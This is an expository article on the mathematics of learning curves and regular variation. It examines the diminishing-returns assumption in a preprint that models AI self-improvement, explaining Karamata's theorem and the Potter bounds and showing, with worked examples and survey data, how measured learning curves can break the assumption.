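# Learning curves with regularly varying marginal returns: how expected risk falls with effective compute

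## What a learning curve is and what is being assumed about it

In machine learning, a learning curve gives a system's average error on new cases as a function of the effort spent training it. The idea comes from psychology. In 1885 Hermann Ebbinghaus reported how many repetitions a person needs to memorise increasingly long strings of nonsense syllables, and psychologists later drew similar curves for telegraphy and other skills. Viering and Loog trace the first mention of the term in connection with learning machines to a 1957 issue of the journal *Philosophy* in *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021). Researchers now use these curves to choose between learning methods and to estimate how much extra data or computation would help.

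In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, a November 2025 preprint, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari use a learning curve for a less usual purpose, as one component of a model of AI systems that help to improve themselves. They assume that the curve never rises and that, in the long run, its slope behaves roughly like a power of the effort spent. The assumption about the slope matters a good deal because it determines how quickly the gains from further training shrink.

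### Loss, risk and the floor

A loss function compares a prediction with the right answer and returns a number, which is larger when the prediction is worse. For a temperature forecast, the loss might be the squared error. For a yes-or-no classifier, it might be 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. Language models predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and their usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The loss on a token is 0.69 nats if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 nats if the model gave it a probability of one in a hundred.

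Expected risk is the average of this loss over the new cases the system might be given, each weighted by how often it occurs. In the notation of Viering and Loog, a predictor h has risk R(h) = ∫ L(y, h(x)) dP(x, y), where x is the input, y the right answer, L the loss and P the probability distribution of cases. The training examples are also a random draw, and an unlucky draw gives a worse predictor, so Viering and Loog average again over possible training sets to get the expected learning curve. In practice nobody knows P, so researchers estimate the risk on cases they held back from training.

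More training usually cannot bring the risk down to zero, because text is partly unpredictable even to an ideal predictor. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) describes this smallest achievable loss as the "entropy of natural text". The floor of a particular curve, written ℓ∞, can be higher than this, depending on what the trainer holds fixed. In *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Novikov (2026) splits the gap between a trained model and the ideal predictor into approximation error, which comes from the limits of the model class and does not shrink with more data, and estimation error, which comes from having seen too few examples and does shrink. A small model that gets ever more data will therefore level off at the best risk that a model of its kind can reach, which may be well above the entropy of text. The training method can also create a floor.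 Novikov notes that with noisy updates of constant size, the loss settles at a level proportional to the size of the update.

Excess risk, e(z) = ℓ(z) − ℓ∞, is how much further expected risk can fall, where z is the effort and ℓ(z) is the expected risk at that effort. Novikov measures excess risk relative to the ideal predictor, so his version includes the approximation error. The marginal return, m(z) = −ℓ′(z), is the fall in expected risk per extra unit of effort. The minus sign makes it positive when the curve slopes down.

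### Three curves that share the name

The definitions so far leave open what "effort" is, and the literature puts at least three different quantities on the horizontal axis.

In the study of generalisation, the oldest choice for the horizontal axis is sample size. Each point comes from a separate training run on n examples, and the curve shows how performance on unseen cases changes as n grows. Viering and Loog reserve the name "learning curve" for this kind of curve, while the survey *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) uses the term "observation learning curve".

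Many people who train neural networks instead use "learning curve" to mean the error of one system against the number of training steps. The dataset stays fixed (often at around 90% of the available data, according to the same survey) and the algorithm goes over it repeatedly. The survey's term for this is "iteration learning curve", while Viering and Loog prefer "training curve". Along this curve the learner only gets more out of the examples it already has, without any new information about the world.

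The third curve, which researchers usually call a scaling law, plots risk against total resources, meaning model size, data and computation. Novikov writes it as a function of all three, which describes a surface, so drawing it as a single line requires a rule for allocating the resources. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) gives one such rule by estimating, for each model size, the number of training tokens that makes the best use of computation. It defines computation c as six times the number of tokens times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), then fits L₀ + a·c^(−b) to the losses, where L₀ is the estimated floor. Each point on the fitted line represents a different model at the end of its training run, so the line does not show how a single model's loss changes during training.

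The shape of a learning curve depends on what its horizontal axis measures. Novikov shows that for a sufficiently well-behaved, bowl-shaped training objective, each step of gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting a model in small steps) removes at least a fixed share of the remaining error, so the error falls exponentially with the number of steps. He reports that excess risk follows a power law in sample size in the great majority of problems. He therefore considers it meaningless to call a learning curve "exponential" or "power-law" without naming its horizontal axis.

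The learning curve in the preprint by Jafari and colleagues is a type of scaling law. Its horizontal axis is a single quantity called effective effort, or effective compute, which combines usable computation, data and energy and also rises with the efficiency of algorithms. Curves over sample size or training steps provide only indirect evidence about the preprint's assumption, because changing the horizontal axis can change a curve's shape.

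### A worked example

An example is the curve ℓ(z) = 1.7 + 0.3·z^(−0.15), where the loss is in nats per token and z = 1 is today's scale of training. The numbers are invented, but *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* fits a formula of the same form to real models. The floor is 1.7 and the excess risk is 0.3·z^(−0.15). The marginal return, −ℓ′(z), is 0.045·z^(−1.15).

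| Effective compute z | Expected risk ℓ(z) | Excess risk e(z) | Marginal return m(z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 0.300 | 0.0450 |
| 10 | 1.912 | 0.212 | 0.0032 |
| 100 | 1.850 | 0.150 | 0.00023 |

Over this hundredfold increase, the excess risk falls by half, while the marginal return falls by a factor of about 200. For this curve, the marginal return is m(z) = 0.15·e(z)/z, so the halving of the excess risk e(z) contributes a factor of 2 and the division by z contributes a factor of 100.

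The marginal return falls so sharply mostly because each unit of z is a smaller share of the total than the one before. One unit equals today's entire training effort. Going from z = 1 to z = 2 doubles the effort and lowers the risk by about 0.030, while going from z = 100 to z = 101 increases the effort by only 1% and lowers the risk by about 0.0002. Returns decline much more slowly when measured per tenfold increase in effort. The first tenfold increase lowers the risk by 0.088 and the second by 0.062, which is 29% less. A claim about diminishing returns to scale should specify which measure it uses, because a developer whose resources grow by a constant factor each year faces the slower decline.

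Even with the gentler decline, each halving of the excess takes roughly a hundredfold increase in z, and a developer would need about 154,000 times today's effective compute to reach a risk of 1.75. The change in the model's predictions is easy to overestimate. A loss of 2.0 nats corresponds to a typical (geometric mean) probability of 13.5% on the correct token, which rises to 15.7% at z = 100 and would be 18.3% at the floor.

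### The assumption as its authors state it

Early in their preprint, Jafari and colleagues assume only that the learning curve ℓ is nonincreasing and continuous, with a finite left derivative on bounded ranges. They state the full assumption later, under the heading "Learning-curve link and diminishing returns". There, ℓ is a nonincreasing expected risk, differentiable almost everywhere (except on a set of points of total length zero), and its slope is "regularly varying at infinity with index −ρ−1" for some ρ from 0 to 1 inclusive. Because a falling curve has a negative slope, the condition applies to −ℓ′(z), the marginal return.

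Regular variation is a statement about ratios. The marginal return varies regularly with power −ρ−1 if, for every positive number λ,

m(λz)/m(z) → λ^(−ρ−1) as z → ∞.

When effective compute is large enough, every tenfold increase in it multiplies the marginal return by nearly the same factor. In the worked example, where ρ = 0.15, the factor is exactly 10^(−1.15), or about 0.071, whatever the starting point. A larger ρ means that the excess shrinks faster. With ρ = 1 and the same formula, a tenfold increase in effective compute would leave a tenth of the excess.

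The definition also allows curves that are not exact powers. Suppose the marginal return is z^(−1.15)·log z for large z. Increasing z tenfold from 100 then multiplies the return by 0.071 times an extra factor of 1.5. Starting from z = 10¹⁰, the extra factor is 1.1, and it keeps falling towards 1 as z grows. The logarithm is a slowly varying function, which means that when z is multiplied by a fixed factor, the ratio of the function's new value to its old one tends to 1 as z grows, so the limit is unaffected. The assumption allows any such function as a factor, so it is considerably weaker than assuming that the curve is a power law.

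In the same line as the assumption, the preprint incorrectly presents −ℓ′(z) ≍ z^(−ρ−1) as a consequence, meaning that the ratio of the two sides stays between two positive constants. In the example with the logarithm, the marginal return varies regularly, but the ratio is log z, which grows without limit. The stated bound is an additional restriction on the size of the slowly varying factor, and the theorems on regular variation do not require it.

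Jafari and colleagues neither derive the assumption nor cite a source for it. Their only reference for the learning curve is LeCun, Bengio and Hinton's general review of deep learning, published in *Nature* in 2015. They do treat ρ as something to measure, from the slope of the marginal return on logarithmic axes. So the assumption is probably best read as a convenient hypothesis about the far end of the curve, which data from the observed range might support or undermine.

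The paper uses the learning curve first to convert additional effective compute into growth in capability, with returns that diminish whenever ρ is greater than zero. It then uses these returns to test whether self-improvement could "run away", meaning that capability, or its rate of growth, would become infinite in finite time.

### Expected risk and danger

Expected risk is an average loss, but the word "risk" can be misread as a measure of harm, especially in work about AI safety. Although Novikov describes the loss as the amount of damage that a wrong answer causes, the losses he gives as typical are the squared error and a count of mistakes, and a language model's loss depends only on the probability the model assigned to the next token. None of these depends on the consequences of an error, so a wrong digit in a drug dose can increase the loss as much as a wrong digit in a telephone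 number.

An average also gives rare cases very little weight. Suppose an error would be disastrous in one case in a million, and the loss on those cases rises from 5 nats to 20 as effective compute grows from 1 to 10 in the worked example. This adds 0.000015 to the expected risk, while the curve falls by 0.088 over the same range, so nobody looking at the curve would notice the deterioration.

The preprint's own definitions give a further reason for caution. Jafari and colleagues measure capability by how close the losses on a set of benchmark tasks have come to their floors, so capability rises as loss falls. They worry about capability growing out of control, so in their model a lower expected risk goes together with more of what they regard as potentially dangerous. In a discussion of the rising cost of scaling, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University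 conjectures that relatively small improvements in performance might be enough to "unlock" risky capabilities. If so, changes that matter a great deal could still occur on the flat part of a learning curve.

The probability of a catastrophe is therefore a different quantity from ℓ(z), and it could rise or fall while ℓ(z) declines. Estimating it requires information that the learning curve does not contain, namely what the system can do at a given loss, how often it fails in situations where failure is harmful, and what people use it for.

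## What regularly varying marginal returns imply for the curve

Jafari and colleagues make their assumption about the slope of the learning curve, but a developer is more likely to ask about the curve itself, such as how much excess risk is left and how much effective compute would remove half of it. Karamata theory connects the slope to the curve. The Yugoslav mathematician Jovan Karamata started the subject in 1930, according to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Karamata theory*, and its standard reference is the monograph *Regular Variation* by Bingham, Goldie and Teugels (1987), which opens with a chapter on it.

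### Regular and slow variation

A positive function f, such as the marginal return, varies regularly with power p if f(λz)/f(z) → λ^p as z → ∞ for every positive λ. It varies slowly if p = 0. Dividing a regularly varying function by z^p leaves a slowly varying one, so every regularly varying function has the form z^p·L(z), where L varies slowly. Textbooks call p the index, but for learning curves it is easier to use that word for ρ, defined by writing the marginal return's power as p = −ρ−1.

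The logarithm is slowly varying. Since log(λz) = log λ + log z, the ratio log(λz)/log z equals 1 + log λ/log z, and the second term vanishes as z grows, though z may have to be very large. For λ = 1,000, the ratio is 2.5 at z = 100, 1.5 at z = 10⁶ and 1.1 at z = 10³⁰. The lecture notes *Regularly varying functions* (Kevei, 2019) list other examples, including any power of log z, log log z, and exp((log z)^a) for a between 0 and 1.

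The function f(z) = exp(cos(log z)), an exercise in Soulier's (2009) *Some applications of regular variation in probability and statistics*, is not slowly varying. It oscillates between about 0.37 and 2.72, completing one cycle each time z grows by a factor of e^(2π), or about 535. If λ is exactly that factor, the ratio f(λz)/f(z) is 1 at every z, as it would be for a constant function. But if λ = e^π, or about 23, the cosine changes sign and the ratio becomes exp(−2cos(log z)), which has no limit because it keeps oscillating between about 0.14 and 7.4 as z grows. The definition therefore has to cover every λ, since comparing only training runs whose z differs by a factor of 535 would miss the oscillation.

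A slowly varying function can swing repeatedly between values arbitrarily close to zero and arbitrarily large values. An example is the function exp((log z)^(1/3)·cos((log z)^(1/3))), from another of Kevei's exercises. It varies slowly because each swing takes a much larger multiplication of z than the one before.

The power λ^p on the right-hand side of the definition follows from the existence of the limit. Suppose only that f(λz)/f(z) tends to some positive number g(λ) for every λ. Multiplying z by λ and then by μ is the same as multiplying it by λμ, so g(λμ) = g(λ)·g(μ). If f is measurable (a technical condition that practically every function of interest meets), the only solutions are powers, so g(λ) = λ^p for some p.

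### The Potter bounds

The definition fixes λ and then sends z to infinity. A planner would rather compare two levels of effective compute that may be any distance apart, and the Potter bounds allow this. In Soulier's version, f varies regularly with power p, and one may choose any C greater than 1 and any positive ε. Then there is a threshold z₀ such that, whenever y ≥ x ≥ z₀,

(1/C)·(y/x)^(p−ε) ≤ f(y)/f(x) ≤ C·(y/x)^(p+ε).

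With C = 1.1 and ε = 0.05, if a marginal return has power −1.15, then beyond the threshold a hundredfold increase in effective compute divides it by between 144 and 276. An exact power law would divide it by 200. The same constants work for a thousandfold or a millionfold increase, but the range is wider for larger increases.

The theorem gives no value for the threshold, which depends on the slowly varying factor. If that factor is constant, the bounds hold everywhere. If the marginal return is z^(−1.15)·log z, the bounds with these constants hold only from about z = 270,000. If z = 1 is today's scale of training, that is far beyond anything a developer could check soon. Some other slowly varying factors would put the threshold even further out, so the guarantee is useful only to someone with reason to think they have already passed it.

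Jafari and colleagues use but misstate inequalities of this type for two other functions in their model. They bound L(I)/L(J) below by (I/J)^(−ε)/c and above by c·(I/J)^ε for all large I and J, but the lower bound exceeds the upper one when I is much smaller than J. Kevei's version avoids this by using the larger of the two powers as the upper bound, and Soulier's by requiring y ≥ x, so the error is easy to fix.

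### From the slope to the curve

Excess risk is the total improvement still to come, so it is the sum of all the marginal returns from the present level of effective compute onwards:

e(z) = ∫ m(u) du, with u running from z to infinity.

This requires the slope to account for all of the curve's fall. Differentiability almost everywhere is not enough, because the curve could also drop in sudden steps that are not reflected in its slope. Jafari and colleagues rule out such steps by assuming, earlier in their preprint, that the curve is continuous and has a finite left derivative.

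Karamata's theorem evaluates the integral for large z. The argument, which follows Kevei's, is short. Substituting u = tz gives

e(z)/(z·m(z)) = ∫ m(tz)/m(z) dt, with t running from 1 to infinity.

By regular variation, the function inside the integral tends to t^(−ρ−1) as z grows. If ρ is positive, the integral of t^(−ρ−1) from 1 to infinity is 1/ρ. The remaining worry is whether the limit of the integral equals the integral of the limit, which can fail over an infinite range. Here the Potter bounds do their work. They keep m(tz)/m(z) below a constant times t^(−ρ−1+ε), and if ε is smaller than ρ, this ceiling has a finite integral, which is enough to justify the exchange. Therefore

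e(z) ~ z·m(z)/ρ,

where the sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1. It follows that excess risk varies regularly with power −ρ. Integrating adds one to the power and divides by ρ, just as it would for an exact power law, while the slowly varying factor passes through, in the phrase of Encyclopedia of Mathematics, as if it "behaves asymptotically like a constant".

The product z·m(z) is the improvement that doubling effective compute would bring if the marginal return stayed at its present value. The theorem's formula gives a total remaining improvement of 1/ρ times this amount, which is twice the amount for ρ = 0.5 and about 6.7 times for ρ = 0.15. The formula is exact in the earlier worked example, where the curve is an exact power law above its floor. At z = 1, 0.045/0.15 gives the full excess of 0.3.

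The local exponent is the downward slope of excess risk on log-log axes, and it equals z·m(z)/e(z). By the theorem, it tends to ρ if marginal returns vary regularly and ρ is positive.

The local exponent can converge to the index slowly. For the marginal return z^(−1.15)·log z, integration by parts gives the excess exactly, as z^(−0.15)·(log z/0.15 + 1/0.15²). The local exponent of this curve is 0.061 at z = 100 and 0.116 at z = 10¹⁰, and it does not come within 10% of its limit, 0.15, until z is about 10²⁶. Using the local exponent at z = 100 as an estimate of the index would give a value too low by more than a factor of two, even though the curve satisfies the assumption.

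Expected risk often averages over several kinds of task, which may improve at different rates. Kevei notes that a sum of two regularly varying functions varies regularly with the larger of the two powers, which for excess risk belongs to the term that declines more slowly. The component that improves most slowly therefore determines the index, even if it is too small to notice at first. Suppose the excess is 5·z^(−0.5) + 0.3·z^(−0.15). At z = 1, the first term makes up nearly all of the excess, and the local exponent is 0.48. The terms are equal at about z = 3,100. By z = 10⁶ the local exponent has dropped to 0.19, and its limit is 0.15.

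### From the curve back to the slope

Researchers measure losses at particular levels of training and rarely observe the slope directly, so to test an assumption about marginal returns, they usually have to infer the slope from excess risk. The monotone density theorem, as stated in *Tail Properties of Multivariate Archimedean Copulas* (2010), gives conditions for doing so: if the excess risk e(z) ~ z^(−ρ)·L(z), where L varies slowly, and the marginal return m(z) is eventually monotone, then m(z) ~ ρ·z^(−ρ−1)·L(z).

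"Eventually monotone" means that from some point on, the marginal return moves in only one direction. For a learning curve that direction must be down, since otherwise the total improvement would be infinite. So the condition means diminishing returns: beyond that point, no extra unit of effective compute brings more improvement than the one before. A falling curve need not have this property, since it could repeatedly flatten for a while and then fall quickly again.

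The proof uses the condition to bound the local exponent. Suppose the marginal return only falls. When effective compute increases from z to 1.1z, the improvement, e(z) − e(1.1z), is at most 0.1·z·m(z), because the return is never higher than at the start. Similarly, the improvement from z/1.1 to z is at least (z − z/1.1)·m(z). Dividing both inequalities by e(z) and using the regular variation of e gives a lower and an upper bound on the local exponent. For ρ = 0.15, it must eventually lie between about 0.142 and 0.158. Replacing 1.1 with a number closer to 1 narrows the interval, and in the limit only 0.15 remains.

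If the marginal return does not vary regularly, the local exponent may not converge, even when the excess risk varies regularly. One example is the marginal return z^(−1.15)·(2 + sin z), which does not vary regularly because the factor 2 + sin z keeps oscillating between 1 and 3. Integrating over many waves cancels the sine's highs against its lows, so the excess risk is asymptotically the same as it would be without the sine, and it varies regularly with power −0.15. The local exponent, however, keeps oscillating between about 0.075 and 0.225. On a plot of excess risk against effective compute, the waves would soon be too small to see.

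The example also contradicts a corollary in Soulier's notes that a continuously differentiable function varies regularly only if its local exponent converges. Li (2025) gives the correct version in *Toward a Hazard Rate Framework for Regular and Rapid Variation* and credits it to Landau. This version requires the slope to be eventually monotone.

The condition can be relaxed a little. *The Causal-Noncausal Tail Processes* (2025) credits the probabilist William Feller with showing that the slope need only be asymptotically equal to some eventually monotone function, which allows ripples that vanish relative to the marginal return. The condition cannot be relaxed further without losing the conclusion, because Kevei and Li both show that any regularly varying function with a negative power (and bounded on finite ranges) is asymptotically equal to a monotone one. For a positive ρ, then, regularly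 varying excess risk implies regularly varying marginal returns exactly when those returns diminish steadily apart from vanishing ripples. Milder conditions are enough for upper and lower bounds without a limit, and *At-the-money short-time call-price asymptotics for new classes of exponential Lévy models* (2026) refers to a later chapter of the monograph by Bingham and colleagues for these conditions.

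Jafari and colleagues start from the slope, so their derivation does not need the monotone density theorem. But evidence for their assumption will mostly come from measured losses. A good power-law fit to those losses supports a claim about marginal returns only if we also assume that returns diminish steadily.

### Which values of ρ are possible

Jafari and colleagues allow any ρ from 0 to 1. The lower end of this range has a mathematical justification. Suppose ρ were −0.1 and the marginal return were z^(−0.9). Between z = 1 and z = 10¹⁰, expected risk would then fall by 90, and with more effective compute it would fall by any amount one cares to name. The same happens with every negative ρ, whatever the slowly varying factor, because the total fall varies regularly with the positive power −ρ and so grows without limit. Expected risk cannot fall below zero, so a negative ρ is impossible.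 (Any other lower limit on risk would do as well.)

When ρ = 0, the marginal return has power −1, and whether the total fall is finite depends on the slowly varying factor. If m(z) = 1/z, each doubling of effective compute lowers the risk by log 2, or about 0.69, forever, which is again impossible. Li gives an example with a finite total fall, in which the marginal return is 1/(z·(log z)²) and the excess is exactly 1/log z, so the risk approaches its floor extremely slowly.

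Anyone who starts from the marginal return must therefore add the condition that its integral to infinity is finite. A learning curve meets this condition because risk cannot be negative. No finite set of data could show whether the integral is finite, though. For example, the return 1/(z·log z) has an infinite integral, yet it lowers the risk by only 4.6 as z goes from 10 to 10¹⁰⁰.

When ρ is 0 and the integral is finite, excess risk varies slowly. The formula z·m(z)/ρ then divides by zero, but the theorem still holds in the form z·m(z)/e(z) → 0. The next doubling of compute therefore removes a share of the remaining excess risk that tends to zero. In Li's example this share is roughly 0.69/log z, or about 5% at z = 10⁶. Slow variation in the excess also doesn't determine how the slope behaves. Even if returns diminish steadily, it implies only that the local exponent tends to zero, and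 Li points out that a limit of zero gives no information about rates.

The preprint is inconsistent when ρ = 0. Jafari and colleagues include this case in their assumption, from which they infer that the marginal return stays within constant factors of z^(−ρ−1). At ρ = 0, the marginal return would then be at least some positive constant divided by z. The integral of that bound is infinite, so expected risk would fall below zero.

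The mathematics does not require ρ to be at most 1. Karamata's theorem applies to every positive ρ, and a curve with excess z^(−2) satisfies the definition as well as one with excess z^(−0.5). Any reason for the cap at 1 has to come from how learning works or from data on actual systems.

### Power laws up to constants

The preprint's inference from regular variation to a power law up to constants fails, as the logarithm in the marginal return has already shown. Eichinger and Winter (2017), in *Regularly Varying Functions, Generalized contents, and the spectrum of fractal strings*, call this relation asymptotic similarity, and its failure is easier to follow in the excess risk. Let e(z) = z^(−0.1)·log z. Then

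e(λz)/e(z) = λ^(−0.1)·(1 + log λ/log z) → λ^(−0.1),

so the excess varies regularly and the index is 0.1. The marginal return is z^(−1.1)·(0.1·log z − 1), which is positive once z exceeds e¹⁰, or about 22,000. From there on the formula describes a genuine falling curve, and the marginal return varies regularly with power −1.1, as it should.

This curve satisfies the assumption, but no power law matches it up to constants. Dividing e(z) by z^(−0.1) leaves log z, which grows without bound. Dividing by a power with a larger exponent, such as z^(−0.09), leaves z^(−0.01)·log z, which tends to zero, and dividing by any power with an exponent below −0.1 leaves a ratio that grows even faster than log z.

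Conversely, a function can stay within a constant factor of a power law without varying regularly. For example, z^(−1.15) exp(cos(log z)) always stays within a factor of 2.72 of z^(−1.15). Regular variation is weaker than such a bound in that it lets the slowly varying factor grow or shrink without limit, but stricter in that it rules out persistent oscillations on a logarithmic scale.

By the Potter bounds, regular variation does guarantee that, for any positive ε, the excess eventually lies between z^(−ρ−ε) and z^(−ρ+ε). The uncertainty is in the exponent, whereas in the preprint it is in a constant factor. This matters over a long range, because an error of 0.01 in the exponent changes the predicted excess by a factor of 1.05 over a hundredfold increase in effective compute, and by a factor of 1.6 over a 10²⁰-fold increase.

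The inference can be read more charitably. Elsewhere in their model, Jafari and colleagues define a sign for approximate equality as equality up to bounded positive factors "on compact sets", that is, on closed and bounded ranges. On such a range of positive z, log z stays between two constants and the inference is true. But it is also trivial, because any two continuous positive functions are equal up to such factors there, whatever their powers. The preprint needs a statement about arbitrarily large z to settle whether growth can run away.

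### The cost of improvement

Since excess risk varies regularly with power −ρ, multiplying effective compute by λ multiplies the excess by roughly λ^(−ρ), when z is large. To cut the excess by a factor k, a developer therefore needs λ^ρ = k, or

λ = k^(1/ρ).

Li proves the general result that if a decreasing function varies regularly with a negative power and tends to zero, then its inverse also varies regularly, with the reciprocal power. Here the inverse gives the effective compute needed to reach a given excess. As the target excess shrinks, cutting it by a further factor of k requires multiplying effective compute by a factor that tends to k^(1/ρ).

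| Index ρ | Effective compute needed to halve the excess | Number of doublings | Effective compute needed to cut the excess to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 | 100 times |
| 0.15 | about 100 times | 6.7 | about 4.6 million times |
| 0.05 | about a million times | 20 | 10²⁰ times |

Halving the excess takes 1/ρ doublings of effective compute. If a developer's effective compute doubled every year, the excess would halve every two years with ρ = 0.5 and every twenty years with ρ = 0.05.

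Because ρ is in the denominator of an exponent, small errors in ρ cause large errors in the estimated compute. Halving the risk takes 141 times as much effective compute if ρ = 0.14, but 76 times as much if ρ = 0.16. Cutting it to a tenth takes about 14 million and 1.8 million times as much, respectively. The compute estimate is therefore only as good as the estimate of ρ, which is itself difficult to obtain from data.

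The rule also holds only in the limit, and for a curve with a slowly varying factor it can be badly wrong at any level of effective compute a developer will reach. The curve z^(−0.1)·log z has an index of 0.1, so the rule predicts that halving it takes 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times the effective compute. Starting from z = 10⁶, it actually takes about a million times, because the growing logarithm offsets much of the decline in z^(−0.1). If the slowly varying factor shrinks instead, a halving takes less effective compute than the rule predicts. For a forecast over a limited range, the average local exponent over that range matters more than the index.

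At ρ = 0, the factor by which z must grow to halve the excess is not constant. If the excess is 1/log z, halving it requires doubling log z, which means squaring z. That is a thousandfold increase from z = 10³, a millionfold increase from z = 10⁶, and a trillionfold increase from z = 10¹². Li describes the inverse of a slowly varying function as rapidly varying, which here means that the factor needed for each further halving eventually exceeds every bound.

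The factor k applies only to excess risk, the part of expected risk above the floor, so expected risk may fall by much less. In the worked example, the hundredfold increase in effective compute that halves the excess risk lowers expected risk by only 7.5%. No amount of effective compute can bring expected risk below the floor, whatever the value of ρ.

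## Which learning curves satisfy the assumption and which do not

Karamata's theorem derives a property of the curve from a property of its slope, but only for curves that meet its conditions. Many learning curves do not meet them, because some rise with more data, some drop in steps that the slope does not capture, and some have a slope whose ratios do not converge. Almost all the evidence is about curves that plot risk against the number of training examples, n, rather than against effective compute.

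### Learners that get worse with more data

One more training example can make a learner worse on average. Loog, Viering and Mey (2020) proved this in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* for several standard methods that pick the model with the lowest average loss on the training examples. These include linear models without an intercept, trained on the squared error, the absolute error or the hinge loss (a common loss for classifiers). For every sample size n, there is some distribution of cases on which such a learner's expected risk rises when it gets one more example. The same is true of estimating the variance of a normal distribution whose mean is known.

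The distribution can be different for each n, so the theorem alone does not give a single curve that keeps rising, but one of the paper's examples does. A learner predicts an output y as h times an input x, and chooses h to minimise the absolute error on its training examples. In 10% of cases x = 1 and y = 1, and in the other 90% x = 0.1 and y = 1. The rare cases are fitted perfectly by h = 1 and the common ones by h = 10. The expected risk is 0.81 for h = 1 and 0.90 for h = 10, so h = 1 is better, but the learner chooses it only if at least one eleventh of the training examples are rare cases. With 11 examples, one rare case is enough, and the learner chooses wrongly 31% of the time. With 12 examples, it needs two and chooses wrongly 66% of the time, so the expected risk rises from 0.838 to 0.869.

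The risk rises again after every multiple of 11, because the next example raises the required number of rare cases by one but supplies at most one. These rises shrink towards zero but never stop, and the learner needs 165 examples to improve on its average result with 11. *Risk-Monotonicity in Statistical Learning* (Mhammedi, 2020) describes the oscillation as perpetual.

The expected risk can also rise over many training examples. In another problem from the paper, the learner uses squared error and the rare case occurs once in 100,000. The expected risk climbs by about 24% between n = 1 and n = 99, because a larger training set is more likely to contain the rare case, which pulls the fitted line away from the common ones. Eventually the common cases outweigh it and the risk falls again.

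Learning theory offers guarantees, for instance that excess risk is at most a constant divided by √n, but Loog and colleagues point out that these are only upper bounds and the curve can zigzag beneath them. They also prove that when a learner estimates the mean of a distribution from bounded data by fitting a normal distribution with fixed covariance, the excess risk is exactly a constant divided by n. This learning curve satisfies the assumption with ρ = 1.

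*A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) reviews two other kinds of bad behaviour that researchers have known about for longer. In peaking, which neural network researchers call sample-wise double descent, the risk rises to a maximum and then falls again. The maximum tends to come where the number of examples roughly matches the model's capacity, which for a simple linear classifier is the number of input variables. The fit is least stable there, and small errors in the estimates change the model a great deal. A single peak is not a serious problem for the assumption, because regular variation concerns only the far end of the curve. But a developer who enlarges the model along with the data also moves the peak, and could in principle stay near it.

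Dipping is worse because the learner does best at some finite sample size and never gets back to that level, even with unlimited data. According to Loog and Viering, dipping requires that the set of models not contain the best predictor and that the learner optimise something other than the measure on the vertical axis. A language model could meet the second requirement if it is judged by the share of exam questions it answers correctly, but not if it is judged by its own training loss.

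### How often measured curves misbehave

In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) estimated how common such curves are in practice. Their Learning Curves Database records the error of standard classifiers on 265 tabular datasets, with each curve averaged over 25 splits of the data. They call a curve ill-behaved if it is significantly non-monotone, meaning that error rises at some point as the training set grows, or significantly non-convex, meaning that returns increase somewhere along the curve. On the 72 most carefully selected datasets, 14.3% of curves were ill-behaved. About 11.1% were non-monotone and 10.3% were non-convex, and many were both. The test found peaking in 4.4% of curves and dipping in 7.1%.

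The true share could be lower or higher. It could be lower because, at a significance level of 5%, up to 5% of the curves could be false alarms, and some curves that appear to dip might recover beyond the largest training set. It could be higher because the strict correction for multiple comparisons probably causes the test to miss many small violations.

A few methods produced most of the ill-behaved curves. Only 1.5% of the curves for decision trees and 3.0% of those for random forests were ill-behaved, compared with 37.7% for linear discriminant analysis and 58.1% for support vector machines with a sigmoid kernel. The figure for small neural networks was 27.9%, although scaling the inputs to mean zero and unit variance removed most of the problem. The learners ran with default settings on datasets much smaller than those in research on scaling laws, so these percentages are weak evidence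 about large language models. They do show that one cannot assume a learning curve will fall. The non-convex curves matter too, because inferring marginal returns from measured losses requires returns that diminish steadily.

### Keeping the best model so far

A developer whose newest model is worse than the last one can keep using the old one. This replaces ℓ(z) with the lowest value the curve has reached at any effective compute up to z, so the new curve cannot rise.

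However, the developer has to estimate which model is better and may be misled by chance. Mhammedi gives a procedure that deals with this for any bounded loss. It can be wrapped around a wide range of learning algorithms, and it switches to a new predictor only when there is strong enough evidence that the new one has a lower risk. With a probability as close to 1 as the user wants, the risk then never rises once the sample exceeds a certain size. A learner that ignores its data and always returns the same predictor would also achieve this, so Mhammedi also requires the risk to approach the best achievable level. His procedure does so at essentially the same rate as the original algorithm.

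The repair can violate another part of the assumption. While the developer keeps an old model, the curve is flat and the marginal return is zero, so the ratio m(λz)/m(z) is undefined. In the example with the absolute error, the repaired curve is flat from 11 examples to 164. If the original curve eventually stops rising, the flat stretches also stop and the repair does no harm. If the original curve keeps having rises forever, the repaired curve never rises, but its marginal return cannot vary regularly. Its excess risk still might vary regularly if the flat stretches are short enough relative to z.

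### Drops that leave no trace in the slope

Jafari and colleagues require the curve to be differentiable almost everywhere. Henri Lebesgue proved that every nonincreasing function has this property, so the requirement excludes no nonincreasing curves. Karamata's theorem requires a stronger condition.

If a developer replaces the model only after every hundredfold increase in effective compute, the excess risk might be 0.3 until z = 100, then 0.15 until z = 10,000, then 0.075 until z = 1,000,000, and so on. Overall, this curve falls about as fast as z^(−0.15). But its slope is zero everywhere except at the drops, so the slope can't be used to work out how far the risk has fallen or will fall.

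A slope of zero is not regularly varying, so this staircase fails the assumption anyway. It satisfies the assumption if we add a small smooth term, 0.05·z^(−0.5), to the excess. The slope then comes entirely from the new term, so the marginal return is 0.025·z^(−1.5), which varies regularly with ρ = 0.5. The curve never rises and is differentiable almost everywhere. At z = 1,000,000, Karamata's formula, z·m(z)/ρ, gives a remaining excess of 0.00005, but the actual excess just after the drop there is about 0.0375, 750 times as much.

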